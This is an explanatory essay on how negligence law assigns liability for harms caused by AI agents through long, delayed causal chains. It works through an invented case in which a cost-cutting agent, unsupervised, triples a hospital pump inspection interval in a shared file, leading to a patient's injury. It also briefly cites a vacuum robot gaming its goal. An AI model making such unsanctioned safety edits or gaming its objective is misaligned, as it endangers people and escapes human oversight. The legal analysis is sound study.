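# Assigning responsibility for harms that AI agents cause through long delayed causal chains

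## How the law traces a harm back to a responsible party

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files or placing orders, without a person approving each step. Some of those actions cause harm only much later, after other software and other people have acted on the result. Courts have dealt with other delayed and indirect injuries for centuries, mostly through negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) under which careless people and companies pay for the injuries they cause. The main difficulty is deciding how far back to trace responsibility, since every injury has causes that run back indefinitely. Judges in England and the United States have developed several tests for deciding which of the people behind those causes must pay, but not all of these tests are compatible.

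The pump case, an invented example, shows why responsibility for such harms is hard to assign. A maintenance firm tells its AI agent to cut costs. The agent edits a file that the firm shares with other companies, changing the inspection interval for hospital infusion pumps (which feed a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate) from 6 months to 18. A second company's software copies the file into the schedule that the inspectors follow. A technician reviewing the schedule notices the odd interval but approves it. Fourteen months after the edit, a pump fails and injures a patient. The pump had passed an inspection shortly before the edit, so it would have been inspected twice more before the failure under the old interval, but was not inspected at all under the new one. In this example, the fault was ordinary wear, which an inspection would have found, so the pump's manufacturer did nothing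 wrong.

That leaves five possible defendants. The developer is the company that built and trained the model the agent runs on. The deployer is the maintenance firm, which put the agent to work. The other three are the second company, the technician and the hospital. The agent itself cannot be a defendant, because only a legal person, such as a human being, a company or a state, can owe damages.

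### The steps of a negligence claim

Law teachers usually divide a negligence claim into four elements. Open Casebook's *Duty I*, a chapter of a free online textbook, lists them as duty, breach, causation and damages. Causation has two parts, factual cause and proximate cause, so the patient must prove five things.

Duty is the obligation to take reasonable care. In American law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has this duty, and a firm that sets inspection intervals for hospital equipment plainly creates such a risk. The patient should have little trouble showing that the deployer, the second company or the hospital owed a duty. It is harder to show that the developer did, since it supplied a general tool and knew nothing about pumps.

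Breach is a failure to take that care. A court would look for it in the conduct of the people and companies around the agent. The deployer told an agent to save money and let it rewrite a safety setting with nobody checking. The second company wrote software that accepted a tripled interval without raising an alarm. The technician saw the anomaly and let it pass, and the technician's employer is responsible for that too, because employers are liable for torts that their staff commit at work. The hospital may have done nothing worse than trust its schedule. Against the developer, the patient would have to show that reasonable testing would have revealed the model's tendency to treat inspections as a cost like any other. A court could decide any of these points differently. Questions about distance arise only if somebody was careless, so the discussion below assumes that the deployer was.

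Under the "but for" test, an act is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. An inspector would have found the worn part if the agent had left the interval alone, if the second company's software had rejected the entry, or if the technician had queried it. The edit, the copying and the approval are therefore all factual causes of the injury, and one being a cause does not rule out the others.

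The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, in a version by the legal philosopher John Gardner, adds a condition that could weaken the patient's case. In many legal systems, a negligent motorist who hits someone is liable only if the negligence itself caused the injury. Suppose the deployer was at fault for letting the agent make edits without human sign-off. The deployer could reply that a human reviewer would have let this edit through, and could cite the technician, who did let it through.

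Gardner also describes a familiar gap in the "but for" test. Two hunters, acting separately, shoot a third through the heart at the same moment. Neither bullet was necessary for the death, so neither hunter counts as a cause under the test. Some theorists therefore prefer the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. If an agent at the second company had independently made the same edit to its own schedule, both companies would count as causes under the NESS test, but neither would under the "but for" test.

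The last element is damage. No patient had a claim for injury during the fourteen months when the pump went uninspected but kept working, no matter how careless the edit was.

The outcome of the pump case depends on the remaining element, proximate cause. This element requires the factual cause to be tied closely enough to the harm for liability to follow. English lawyers use the terms legal causation and remoteness. Proximate cause has no agreed definition. The legal philosopher Michael Moore's later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation in the Law* lists the usual formulas, such as that the cause must be direct, that the harm must be foreseeable, or that the connection must not be a coincidence. Moore notes that lawyers often treat these formulas as synonyms, though the decided cases show that they are not.

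### Directness and foreseeability

The English Court of Appeal gave the clearest statement of directness in *In re Polemis & Furness, Withy & Co* (1921). Stevedores were moving cases of benzine, a petroleum spirit, between the holds of a ship. Their sling knocked a wooden board into a hold, where it struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark, though some damage from a falling board was to be expected. The company that had chartered the ship was responsible for the stevedores and had to pay for the whole loss, almost £200,000. Lord Justice Scrutton explained that foresight matters in deciding whether an act is negligent. Once it is, the defendant pays for any damage that is directly traceable to the act and does not come from "independent causes having no connection with the negligent act".

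It is unclear how this would apply to the pump case. The injury is easy to trace back to the edit, and the copying and the approval were both connected to the edit because each adopted it. A court could still treat another company's software and another person's decision as independent causes. The Court of Appeal had no reason to decide this, because in its case nobody intervened between the board and the fire.

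Forty years later, the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, rejected the directness rule in an Australian case. The case was *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound* after the ship. The defendants' employees had spilled furnace oil into a bay. The oil congealed on a dock's slipways, for which the dock's owners claimed nothing, but it also caught fire and did great damage. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The Australian appeal court followed the 1921 rule and held them liable, although one of its judges thought that "improbability was heaped upon improbability".

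The Privy Council reversed. Its main argument was that if foresight decides whether a defendant was careless, it should also decide what the defendant pays for. Viscount Simonds supported this with a hypothetical case in which B's carelessness does the same unforeseeable damage to A and to C, but A also suffers some trivial damage that B should have foreseen. Under the directness rule, A recovers for everything and C for nothing, which is hard to defend. The test became whether the damage was of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen. The judgment also matters a great deal for long causal chains because, under it, indirectness is no defence if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the intervening events.

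On this test the patient is in a fairly strong position, because a medical pump that nobody inspects can obviously be expected to injure a patient. The deployer would describe the events more narrowly, arguing that nobody at the maintenance firm could have predicted that this company's software would copy the file and that this technician would not question the result. The patient would describe them more broadly, arguing that other companies copy shared files and that reviewers often approve what they are given. Much depends on which description the court accepts, and the Privy Council gave no rule for choosing between them.

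### The foreseeable victim

Foreseeability can also concern who gets hurt. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. R. Co* (1928), the New York Court of Appeals decided a claim by Helen Palsgraf, who was standing on a station platform when two railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged a package wrapped in newspaper. The package held fireworks, which exploded when it fell, and the shock knocked over scales that struck her at the other end of the platform.

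Palsgraf lost by four votes to three. Chief Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that negligence is always negligence towards somebody. The guards may have been careless about the man's package, but nothing about it suggested a danger to a woman standing far away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," Cardozo wrote. The railway had breached no duty to Palsgraf, so the question of causation did not arise.

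Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to the world at large and that anyone actually injured may sue. Proximate cause limits this liability, which Andrews took to mean that the law stops tracing events at some point for reasons of convenience and rough justice. Andrews wrote of this limit, "This is not logic. It is practical politics." Andrews offered hints rather than a rule. A court could ask whether the sequence was natural and continuous, whether the cause was a substantial factor, whether there were too many intervening causes, whether a prudent person could have foreseen the result, and whether the result was too remote in time and space. Andrews thought distance in time or space had to count because the greater it is, the more certainly other causes will have intervened.

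The patient in the pump case has a good claim under Cardozo's opinion, because inspection intervals exist to protect patients and a careless interval endangers them. The claim would be harder to make if the second company had reused the file for a hospital unknown to the maintenance firm, though anyone who edits a shared file has some notice that strangers may rely on it. Under Andrews's hints, the claim is less secure than Palsgraf's was, because by his account her injury involved no delay and almost no distance, while the patient's came fourteen months later, after two other parties had handled the error.

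### The risk standard

Much American discussion now starts from the Restatement of Torts. The American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and professors, writes this summary of the law, which courts may choose to adopt. Section 29 of the third Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, sets out the risk standard, which limits liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". The drafters wanted to replace the word "proximate" with "scope of liability", partly because the liable party is often not the one nearest to the injury in space or time.

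*Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023), a draft article, uses a stock example in which someone carelessly gives a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on another person's toe. The gift was careless because the child might shoot somebody, and the bruised toe did not result from that risk, so the giver is not liable for it. A much older case, *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch*, included in Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause*, follows the same reasoning. A streetcar driver was breaking the speed limit when a rotten tree blew down on the car. His speed put the car under the tree at the wrong moment, but speeding does not make a tree more likely to fall, so he could still recover damages from the town that had left the tree standing.

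This test fits the patient's claim best. Tripling the interval was careless because a fault might go unnoticed and hurt a patient, and that is what happened. The test would exclude some other consequences of the edit. If having fewer inspections had led the hospital to move its test bench into a corridor, and a visitor had tripped over it, the edit would be a factual cause of the fall, but the deployer would not be liable to the visitor.

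Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, disputes that courts decide cases this way and argues that their results match three separate limits instead. A defendant is not liable if the harm would have happened anyway without any wrongdoing, if there was a superseding cause, or if the harm did not result from a foreseeable risk playing out before the danger had died down. A Texas case that Abrams recounts illustrates the third limit. In 1989 a defective pump caught fire at a Texaco plant. About two hours later, with the fire out, an employee who had gone to deal with a faulty valve took a shortcut over a wet pipe rack and slipped. The Texas Supreme Court held that the pump's manufacturer was not liable, because the crisis had passed or the employee had left the safe route. In the hospital case, by contrast, the danger the edit created was as great in the fourteenth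 month as in the first, and probably greater, because the part was wearing out.

### Acts that come in between

A later act that also helps cause the harm is an intervening act. If it frees the earlier party from liability, lawyers call it a superseding cause and say it has broken the chain of causation.

In *Williams v. Wiewel* (1976), the Illinois Appellate Court quoted two relevant rules from the second Restatement of 1965. Under section 448, another person's deliberate tort or crime is a superseding cause unless the defendant realized, or should have realized, that the situation might give someone the chance to commit it. Under section 449, another person's act, whether innocent, negligent or criminal, does not protect the defendant if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless. Section 449 helps the patient a good deal, because if it was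 careless to put an unchecked number into a file that others would trust, the hazard was that they would trust it.

Section 34 of the third Restatement goes further and applies the risk standard to every intervening act, human or natural. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, give the example of a train driver who carelessly fails to sound the horn and a careless motorist who then pushes a stopped car into the train's path. Under section 34 both are liable, and a jury divides the damages between them by percentage. An older approach would have counted only the motorist's act as the cause, because it came last. Under section 34, the wrongfulness of the intervening act does not matter in itself. If a badly made car stalls on the tracks and the train driver runs it down on purpose, section 34 treats the driver's act, in deciding the manufacturer's liability, like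 a sinkhole opening under the car, because both are freak events outside the risk.

Goldberg and Zipursky think this misdescribes the law. Judges have often refused, without letting a jury decide, to make one party pay for having enabled another's wrong. In 1999, for example, a federal appeals court threw out a suit against a fertilizer manufacturer over a terrorist bombing. Some more recent decisions are closer to the Restatement. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounted a lower court's ruling that even a crime does not break the chain if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the scope of the foreseeable risks. Abrams describes a dispute over a Snapchat filter that let users display their speed on a photo. A driver using it at 107 miles per hour hit another car. A trial court dismissed the injured man's claim against Snapchat, partly on the ground that the driver's criminal speeding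 had broken the chain. In 2022 the Georgia Supreme Court disagreed, and held that the question was whether a prudent manufacturer would have foreseen an appreciable risk of some harm. This dispute is more like the pump case than most are, since the defendant contributed software and a person made the last mistake.

The main rival to accounts based on policy or foresight is H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). It argues that a chain breaks for reasons rooted in the ordinary idea of a cause. People who ask what caused a fire are looking for something abnormal or for somebody's choice, so they don't cite the oxygen in the room, which is normal. Experiments support both principles, according to Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law*. The search backwards from a harm stops at a free, deliberate and informed human act. If someone finds a knife that a colleague left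 on a desk and stabs a rival with it, the stabber, not the colleague, caused the death.

The technician's approval did not break the causal chain under the requirements that Moore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draws from the cases. For a human act to break the chain, the person must act after the defendant, contribute significantly to the harm, and act independently of any motive that the defendant supplied. The person must also be a responsible adult of sound mind who acts voluntarily and without coercion. Finally, the person must be highly culpable, which usually means intending the harm and sometimes means recklessness, but never mere negligence. The technician meets most of these conditions but fails the last. The technician approved deliberately but did not intend the injury, and noticing that a number looks odd falls well short of knowing that a pump will fail. If the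 technician had understood the danger and signed anyway to get home early, that would look like recklessness, and the deployer would have a stronger defence.

An older Georgia decision, *Atlantic Coast Line Railroad v. Daniels* (1911), is more favorable to the deployer. In the opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Liability)*, Judge Powell wrote that a later negligent act can break the causal chain if the person who committed it had the effects of the earlier negligence "consciously before him" and the new act was the preponderating cause. The technician fits that description fairly closely. Powell also treated the workings of inanimate things as mere conditions, so the copying software could not break the chain, though the company that wrote it could still be at fault.

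Gardner's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article sorts these cases another way, by whether the defendant gave other people a reason to act or merely an opportunity. The defendant carries more of the risk of what others do when given a reason. If a burglary gives a dishonest police officer an opportunity to steal from the victim's house, the burglar is not responsible for the officer's theft. An entry in an official-looking schedule is more than an opportunity, because it gives people some reason, though a poor one, to think that whoever set the interval had thought about it.

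Abrams would start from the injury instead. On this view, a court traces the chain back until it reaches parties who can bear the whole responsibility, and stops there regardless of how long the chain is. In the pump case, the court would reach the hospital and the technician before the deployer, and the developer last. The deployer would then argue that the technician can bear all of the responsibility, which returns the dispute to how bad the technician's mistake was.

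### A long chain that held

*Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928), decided by the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, involved a causal chain that resembles the pump case in several ways. A few days before Christmas 1924, a shopkeeper sold an air rifle and ammunition to thirteen-year-old Richard Kevans. The sale was a crime because Richard was under sixteen. His mother sent him back for a refund. The shopkeeper refused, so she took the gun away, meaning to keep it until he was older. In June 1925 Richard found it. He and a friend took turns shooting at a paper target in a neighbour's cellar, and a shot by the friend went through the target and blinded a seven-year-old in one eye.

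The shopkeeper had to pay $23,000 to the child and the child's father. It made no difference that another boy fired the gun, because boys share such things, or that six months had passed. Judge Sherman found the mother's intervention the most serious problem. He considered a rule, stated by the legal scholar Joseph Beale, that courts stop following a defendant's force once it has "come to rest in a position of apparent safety". Sherman held that the force had not come to rest, because the boy still wanted the gun, the unlawful sale still made his wanting it dangerous, and the mother's "ineffectual check" had not changed that.

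The decision helps the patient on delay and on the number of people involved, but much less on the technician's role. Richard's mother tried to stop the danger and failed, while the technician looked at it and let it through. Sherman distinguished two earlier cases in which adults had acted more like the technician. In one, a mother allowed her son to keep some dynamite caps, and in the other, a boy's mother and aunt handed him gunpowder. Sherman said the mother's permission in the dynamite case had established "a new agency". The deployer would argue that the technician's approval did the same. The patient would answer that a mother who lets her son keep dynamite caps knows what she is permitting, while a technician looking at one strange number among many may not.

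The decision also has limits as a precedent. A single trial judge decided the case, and the shopkeeper had wilfully broken a statute meant to prevent this kind of accident, whereas the deployer may have broken none. Another New York ruling, the New York Supreme Court's *Sickles v. Montgomery Ward Co* (1957), cited the decision with approval. But the Illinois Appellate Court had earlier held in *Hartnett v. Boston Store* (1914) that selling a rifle to a fifteen-year-old was not the proximate cause of a third person's injury. Sherman did not follow *Hartnett* because the shop in that case had sold the gun without ammunition.

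### What "remote" can mean

Lawyers use "remote" for at least five different things, and a harm can be remote in one sense and close in another.

| Sense of "remote" | Tests on which it counts | In the pump case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many steps | Andrews's hints | Edit, copying, approval, missed inspections, failure |
| Long delay | Andrews's hints | Fourteen months |
| Physical distance | Andrews's hints; for Cardozo, only as a sign of who was in danger | Of little importance, since files travel anywhere |
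| Low probability | Foreseeable kind of harm; foreseeable victim; risk standard | Low for any one pump, much higher across many |
| Other agents in between | Directness, if they are independent; rules on intervening acts; Hart and Honoré | The second company and the technician |

Counting the steps between an act and a harm has had little success as a test by itself. New York once had a rule that a railway whose sparks started a fire paid for the first building that burned but not for the next, and Abrams notes that every other American jurisdiction has rejected it. Physical distance has been little more successful as a test. When Palsgraf asked for her case to be heard again, the New York Court of Appeals said in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928) that she would have lost even if she had stood nearer to the explosion, because nobody could have expected a harmless-looking package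 to hurt her there either.

Probability matters on most of the tests, but not always at the same stage. Under the directness rule, the likelihood of damage helps settle whether the defendant was careless but plays no role after that. Under the risk standard, it matters in deciding which dangers made the conduct careless. Hart and Honoré give the most weight to other agents, and look at the quality of the intervener's choice. Under the Restatement, the test is whether that choice was among the things to be guarded against. The two approaches tend to agree on a foreseeable blunder, like the technician's, but differ on a foreseeable and deliberate crime.

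Delay has the weakest legal support of the five, although the second Restatement lists lapse of time among the factors a court may weigh. The shopkeeper in *Henningsen* was held liable after six months, while the manufacturer in the Texas case escaped liability after two hours. Andrews counted time because more causes intervene as it passes, but few did in the pump case. After the technician approved the schedule, nobody changed the inspection interval, and the pump went uninspected for the rest of the fourteen months.

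## The view that ordinary negligence law is enough

Judges developed these tests in cases about oil spills, fireworks and air rifles. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, issued on 7 July 2026, takes the view that the same tests will work for AI agents. The taskforce is an industry-led group with government backing, chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges. Six barristers, including Lavy and Munden, drafted the statement in consultation with a wider group of experts. It covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales.

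The statement does not bind any court, but it may carry weight. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group, points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team "deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be". The statement is therefore a forecast of what English judges would do. They have had little chance to test it, because by the taskforce's own account no court appears to have applied negligence law to an AI failure yet.

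The drafters define AI as "a technology that is autonomous", by which they mean that its outputs are hard to predict from its inputs, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and its users have limited control over what it produces. They expect contracts to settle most disputes among the companies that build, supply and use it. The patient in the pump case has no contract with the maintenance firm, so he or she has to rely on negligence.

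### No vicarious liability for an agent

Vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' torts, requires a tort by another legal person. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. But an employer is still liable when an employee uses an agent carelessly.

This step puts the patient at a disadvantage. If a clerk at the maintenance firm had carelessly tripled the interval, the firm would be liable however well it had trained and supervised the clerk. When an agent makes the same change, the patient has to show that the firm's own decisions were careless, such as the instruction it gave or the checks it left out. A firm that takes reasonable care in replacing its clerks with agents therefore has less liability than it had before.

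Non-delegable duties fill part of the gap. Someone who owes such a duty, as an employer does to its staff and a hospital to its patients, cannot pass it on by giving the work to somebody else. The taskforce added these duties to the final text after consulting on a draft, according to a law firm's comparison of the two versions, Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). In the taskforce's example, an NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals) buys a diagnostic tool from a developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe, according to another law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The trust could then claim a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute.

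### Proving what caused the harm

The taskforce sees little difficulty in applying the "but for" test to most AI harms. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that in many cases the system's autonomy has no bearing on what caused the loss. In the pump case, for example, nobody needs to know why the agent chose 18 months to see that the new interval cancelled two inspections.

The agent's opacity matters more when the patient tries to connect the injury to the deployer's carelessness. If the complaint is that the firm gave a reckless instruction, the patient has to show what the agent would have done under a better one. The taskforce suggests that experts could test this by rerunning the system with different inputs or guardrails. In the pump case, an expert could set the agent the same task a few hundred times, with and without an order to leave safety settings alone, and count how often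 it lengthened the interval. The patient only has to show that the better instruction would probably have prevented the edit, so the agent need not behave the same way every time. This evidence may be better than anything a court can get about a human employee, because nobody can put an employee back in the same position with no memory of the accident. But it depends on somebody having kept the same version of the model and the files it was working on.

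English judges already apply a principle of "claimant benevolence" when records are missing. If a defendant's breach of duty has made the facts hard to prove, the court treats the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), a barrister's guide for personal injury lawyers, traces the principle to a 2010 Court of Appeal decision. The taskforce would extend it to developers who should have made sure their systems recorded certain inputs but did not, and to professionals who should have written down why an output seemed reliable but did not. This might include the technician in the pump case, if good practice called for a note explaining the odd interval.

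Sometimes the "but for" test gives an unacceptable answer even when the evidence is complete, as it did for the two hunters. English law addresses some of these cases with a principle called material contribution to damage. It applies when several parties each breach a duty and contribute to a single harm, although no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) recounts the statement's example of two waste plants, one with human staff and one using an AI system. Both negligently discharge the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution over a threshold.

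Suppose there is a third plant, all three discharge the same amount, and any two discharges would have been enough to cross the threshold. All three plants escape liability under a strict "but for" test, as the hunters did. Under the material contribution principle, each counts as a cause, because the harm would not have happened without their combined breaches. English courts have used the principle mostly in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, though the UK Supreme Court recently endorsed it more generally. The taskforce sees "no reason in principle" not to apply it to AI.

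The patient in the pump case does not need this principle, because the edit, the copying and the approval each pass the "but for" test. The patient would need it if the schedule required approval from two of three technicians and all three carelessly approved it. Each technician could then argue that the other two approvals were enough, and without the principle the patient could not hold any of them liable.

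### Misuse by others and acts of the agent itself

On legal causation, the taskforce separates harm that a bad actor does with AI from harm that the AI does by itself.

A bad actor's misuse of an AI will usually break the chain of causation. The drafters compare an AI developer to a knife manufacturer, who presumably knows that some buyers will stab people but is generally not liable when one does, because the criminal made an independent decision. In their view, a developer or deployer could still be liable if it failed to prevent misuse that it could and should have prevented, or if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for liability to apply.

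A&O Shearman doubt that the comparison is as strong as the taskforce suggests, since misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage than misuse of a knife. They also point to *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which a shipbroker had sold a ship for scrap, knowing it would probably go to a Bangladeshi yard with dangerous working practices. The Court of Appeal thought it at least arguable that the broker owed a duty of care for creating a source of danger. The taskforce accepts that it is "not impossible" for a developer to be liable on the same ground, but expects such cases to be rare.

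The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the factors the drafters think will matter: what the system can and cannot do, how autonomous it is, and how much supervision somebody exercised or should have exercised.

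Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that if an AI agent's acts could break the chain of causation, as a criminal's decision does, there might be nobody left to hold responsible. The UKJT statement recognises that an agent's acts resemble human decisions, which might favour letting them break the chain, but it also draws an analogy with children. Courts do not usually let a child's act break the chain, even if the child acted deliberately, and the New York shopkeeper who sold the air rifle to Richard Kevans lost on much the same reasoning. California has gone further and barred by statute the defence that an AI acted autonomously.

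The words "of the kind in question" again raise the issue of whether to describe something narrowly or broadly, this time the agent's act. Nobody foresaw that the agent would rewrite one cell in a shared maintenance file, but in broader terms, an agent told to cut costs cut one it should have left alone. The broad description is more natural because researchers have known for years that AI systems reach their targets in unwanted ways. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, cites the textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects dust in order to collect it again, and argues that for existing systems the type of output is generally foreseeable even when the particular output is not. A deployer who accepts this would find it hard to argue that the edit was unforeseeable.

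### Makers of general-purpose models

The "highly likely" conclusion covers developers as well as deployers, yet the taskforce also expects makers of general-purpose models to be liable less often than other companies in the supply chain. These positions are compatible because they concern different elements of a negligence claim. The conclusion about autonomous acts is about causation, and means that a party otherwise at fault will rarely escape liability by arguing that the agent acted independently. The taskforce is more lenient toward makers of general-purpose models on an earlier question, whether they owed the victim any duty.

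A company that sells software for reading medical scans knows who will use it and on whom. It may owe patients a duty if it knew or should have known that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. Customers use a general-purpose model to draft letters, write code and set inspection intervals, so it may be difficult to show that its maker should have foreseen any particular use. The taskforce thinks the maker is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A&O Shearman add that English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty towards an indeterminate class of people.

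The maker may still owe a duty where both the use and the harm are foreseeable. Mandagere connects this point with *Raine v OpenAI*, a pending Californian case. The claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to a user's suicide and that OpenAI should have had measures in place to protect vulnerable people. OpenAI replies that the chatbot referred him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. A model's maker can expect distressed people to confide in a chatbot, but might not have expected the model to edit a pump schedule. The argument that such an edit was unforeseeable will weaken as developers sell their models for unattended office work, since changing other people's files is a large part of what those customers pay for.

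A company can also take on a duty by its own conduct. The taskforce suggests that an application developer is more likely to owe a duty if it has sent out updates to deal with a risk of harm. This seems to give developers a reason not to send updates, but A&O Shearman think other pressures outweigh it, because a company that holds back a fix makes an injury more likely and may breach any duty it turns out to have.

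### An economic argument against an overhaul

Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, reaches a similar conclusion by asking which liability rules would lead people to act in ways that most benefit society. If injurers never pay, only victims have a reason to be careful. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for all the harm and so will spend money on prevention as long as it is cheaper than the harm. Under a negligence rule, the injurer has a reason to take the care the law requires, and the victim bears any remaining loss and so has a reason to be careful too. A known weakness of the negligence rule is that it may not discourage injurers from doing too much of a risky activity. For example, a firm that takes reasonable care over each agent has no reason under negligence law to run fewer of them.

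On this view, AI agents are much like other products. They make mistakes, and each gain in accuracy costs far more than the last, so demanding perfection would be wasteful. Herbosch thinks many scholars exaggerate the trouble that AI makes for tort law because they assume that a new technology needs new rules. For instance, causation is hard to prove in much the same way in medical malpractice cases, where it can be unclear whether a treatment would have changed the patient's recovery. Herbosch recommends targeted changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law already imposes strict liability for manufacturing defects.

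Herbosch's argument supports the taskforce's position on an overhaul but gives less support to negligence as the main rule. Herbosch argues that the case for making developers and deployers pay is strongest when the victim never chose to deal with the AI and could not have avoided it. The pump patient is such a victim, since nothing the patient could have done would have changed the inspection interval. The lack of choice is a reason for strict liability, which Herbosch favours for highly complex uses such as autonomous vehicles. However, an agent may also benefit people who never pay for it, and a developer that had to pay for all of the harm while collecting only some of the benefit might hold back a system that does more good than harm.

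### The pump case, party by party

Under English law, the hospital may be the easiest of the five possible defendants to sue, even though it looked the least blameworthy. It owes its patients a non-delegable duty, so the patient would not have to show that the hospital itself was careless. The patient would instead have to show that keeping the pumps safe was integral to the treatment, and that a company the hospital had entrusted with this work was negligent. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin stress that such duties are rare and that the Supreme Court has defined them narrowly. The hospital would reply that it took on a duty to treat patients, not to service machines, but this is a weak answer when the machine is delivering the treatment.

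The deployer is also likely to be liable. The taskforce expects a careless user of AI to be liable for foreseeable harm, and lists failures of testing and human oversight among the ways professionals can be careless. The maintenance firm let its agent change a safety setting without anyone checking. Its best defence is still that a human reviewer would have approved the edit, as the technician later did. The patient could reply that the firm's reviewer would have seen the interval change from 6 months to 18, while the technician may have seen only the new interval.

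The second company resembles the taskforce's developer of a narrow application. Its software had one purpose, and the company knew that inspectors would follow the software's schedules. If the company should have known that the software might copy bad entries, and that people would find them hard to spot, the patient has a good argument that the company owed a duty of care.

The statement changes nothing for the technician, whose employer still pays for any carelessness.

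The developer will probably not be liable. The patient would need evidence that the developer should have foreseen this use, for example that it had advertised the model for maintenance planning or had already issued an update to stop agents from altering safety settings. That leaves the companies between the developer and the patient exposed to liability. A&O Shearman calls application developers the "squeezed middle" because they may be liable to people downstream and unable to recover the money from the model's maker upstream. The deployer and the second company could be in the same position if their contracts with the developer exclude its liability.

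### Whether victims could prove their case

The claims above depend on the patient finding out what happened. No single company in an AI supply chain can see the whole of it, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) observes, and an injured outsider sees much less. The patient knows that a pump failed, but must also learn that a shared file existed, that somebody's agent had changed it fourteen months earlier and that another company's software had copied the change. The patient then needs logs and testing records from companies that have strong reasons not to provide them. Legal scholars have often raised this objection to negligence, according to *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025), an article on responsibility in AI supply chains.

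Flexible tests add to the difficulty. The taskforce repeatedly says that the outcome depends on the facts. This is probably accurate, but it means a patient with a good case cannot be confident of winning before spending a lot on experts. Herbosch concedes that any system based on individual claims is slow and expensive.

The taskforce replies that the problems of proof with AI "are neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. People with industrial diseases often cannot show which exposure made them ill, and victims of clinical negligence often cannot show that proper treatment would have worked. Judges adapted the rules in both fields, most famously for workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Lavy therefore considers the causation gap more theoretical than real.

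This is a good reply to the argument from opacity. A court that can deal with uncertainty about the biology of cancer can probably deal with uncertainty about a model, particularly as experts can rerun the model. The reply is weaker against the argument from long chains. A worker with an industrial disease can usually name the employers and is unsure only which of them caused the illness, whereas the pump patient may not know that the maintenance firm exists. The hospital's non-delegable duty would help, because the patient could sue the hospital and leave it to trace the error back through its contractors and seek a contribution. A cyclist hit by a van whose brake inspections an agent had postponed would have no such defendant, and the van's owner may have done nothing wrong.

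According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also concedes that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops further. The taskforce is confident in the current law partly because it expects future judges to develop it, as earlier judges did in asbestos cases. Injured people had to bring those cases without knowing whether the rules would change in time to help them.

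Lavy also discussed harm without negligence with the Law Gazette, a gap that better evidence would not close. The maintenance firm could have tested its agent thoroughly, told it not to touch safety settings and had a competent person review its edits, and the change could still have slipped through. The second company and the technician could have been equally careful. The patient in the pump case would then bear the loss, because without fault, in the taskforce's words, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but the taskforce thinks it is unlikely to cover pure software. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, is now reviewing that limit.

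## The view that developers should answer for broad kinds of harm

Under English negligence law, the developer in the pump case would probably not be liable, because the maker of a general-purpose model may not have foreseen that anyone would use it to plan maintenance. Some legal scholars think this protects developers too much. They argue that a developer should be liable even if it could not have foreseen the particular accident, so long as the accident belongs to a broad kind of harm that anyone who builds such agents should expect. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives a detailed version of this view for American law. The view depends on an old problem, that a court can make almost any accident look foreseeable or unforeseeable by changing how it describes the events.

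### How the description decides the answer

All three of these descriptions of the pump case are true.

| Level of detail | Description | Could the maintenance firm have foreseen it? | Could the developer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | An AI agent makes an unsupervised edit, and somebody gets hurt | Yes | Yes |
| Middle | An agent told to cut costs lengthens a safety interval in a shared file, other people rely on it, and a patient gets hurt | Yes | Arguably |
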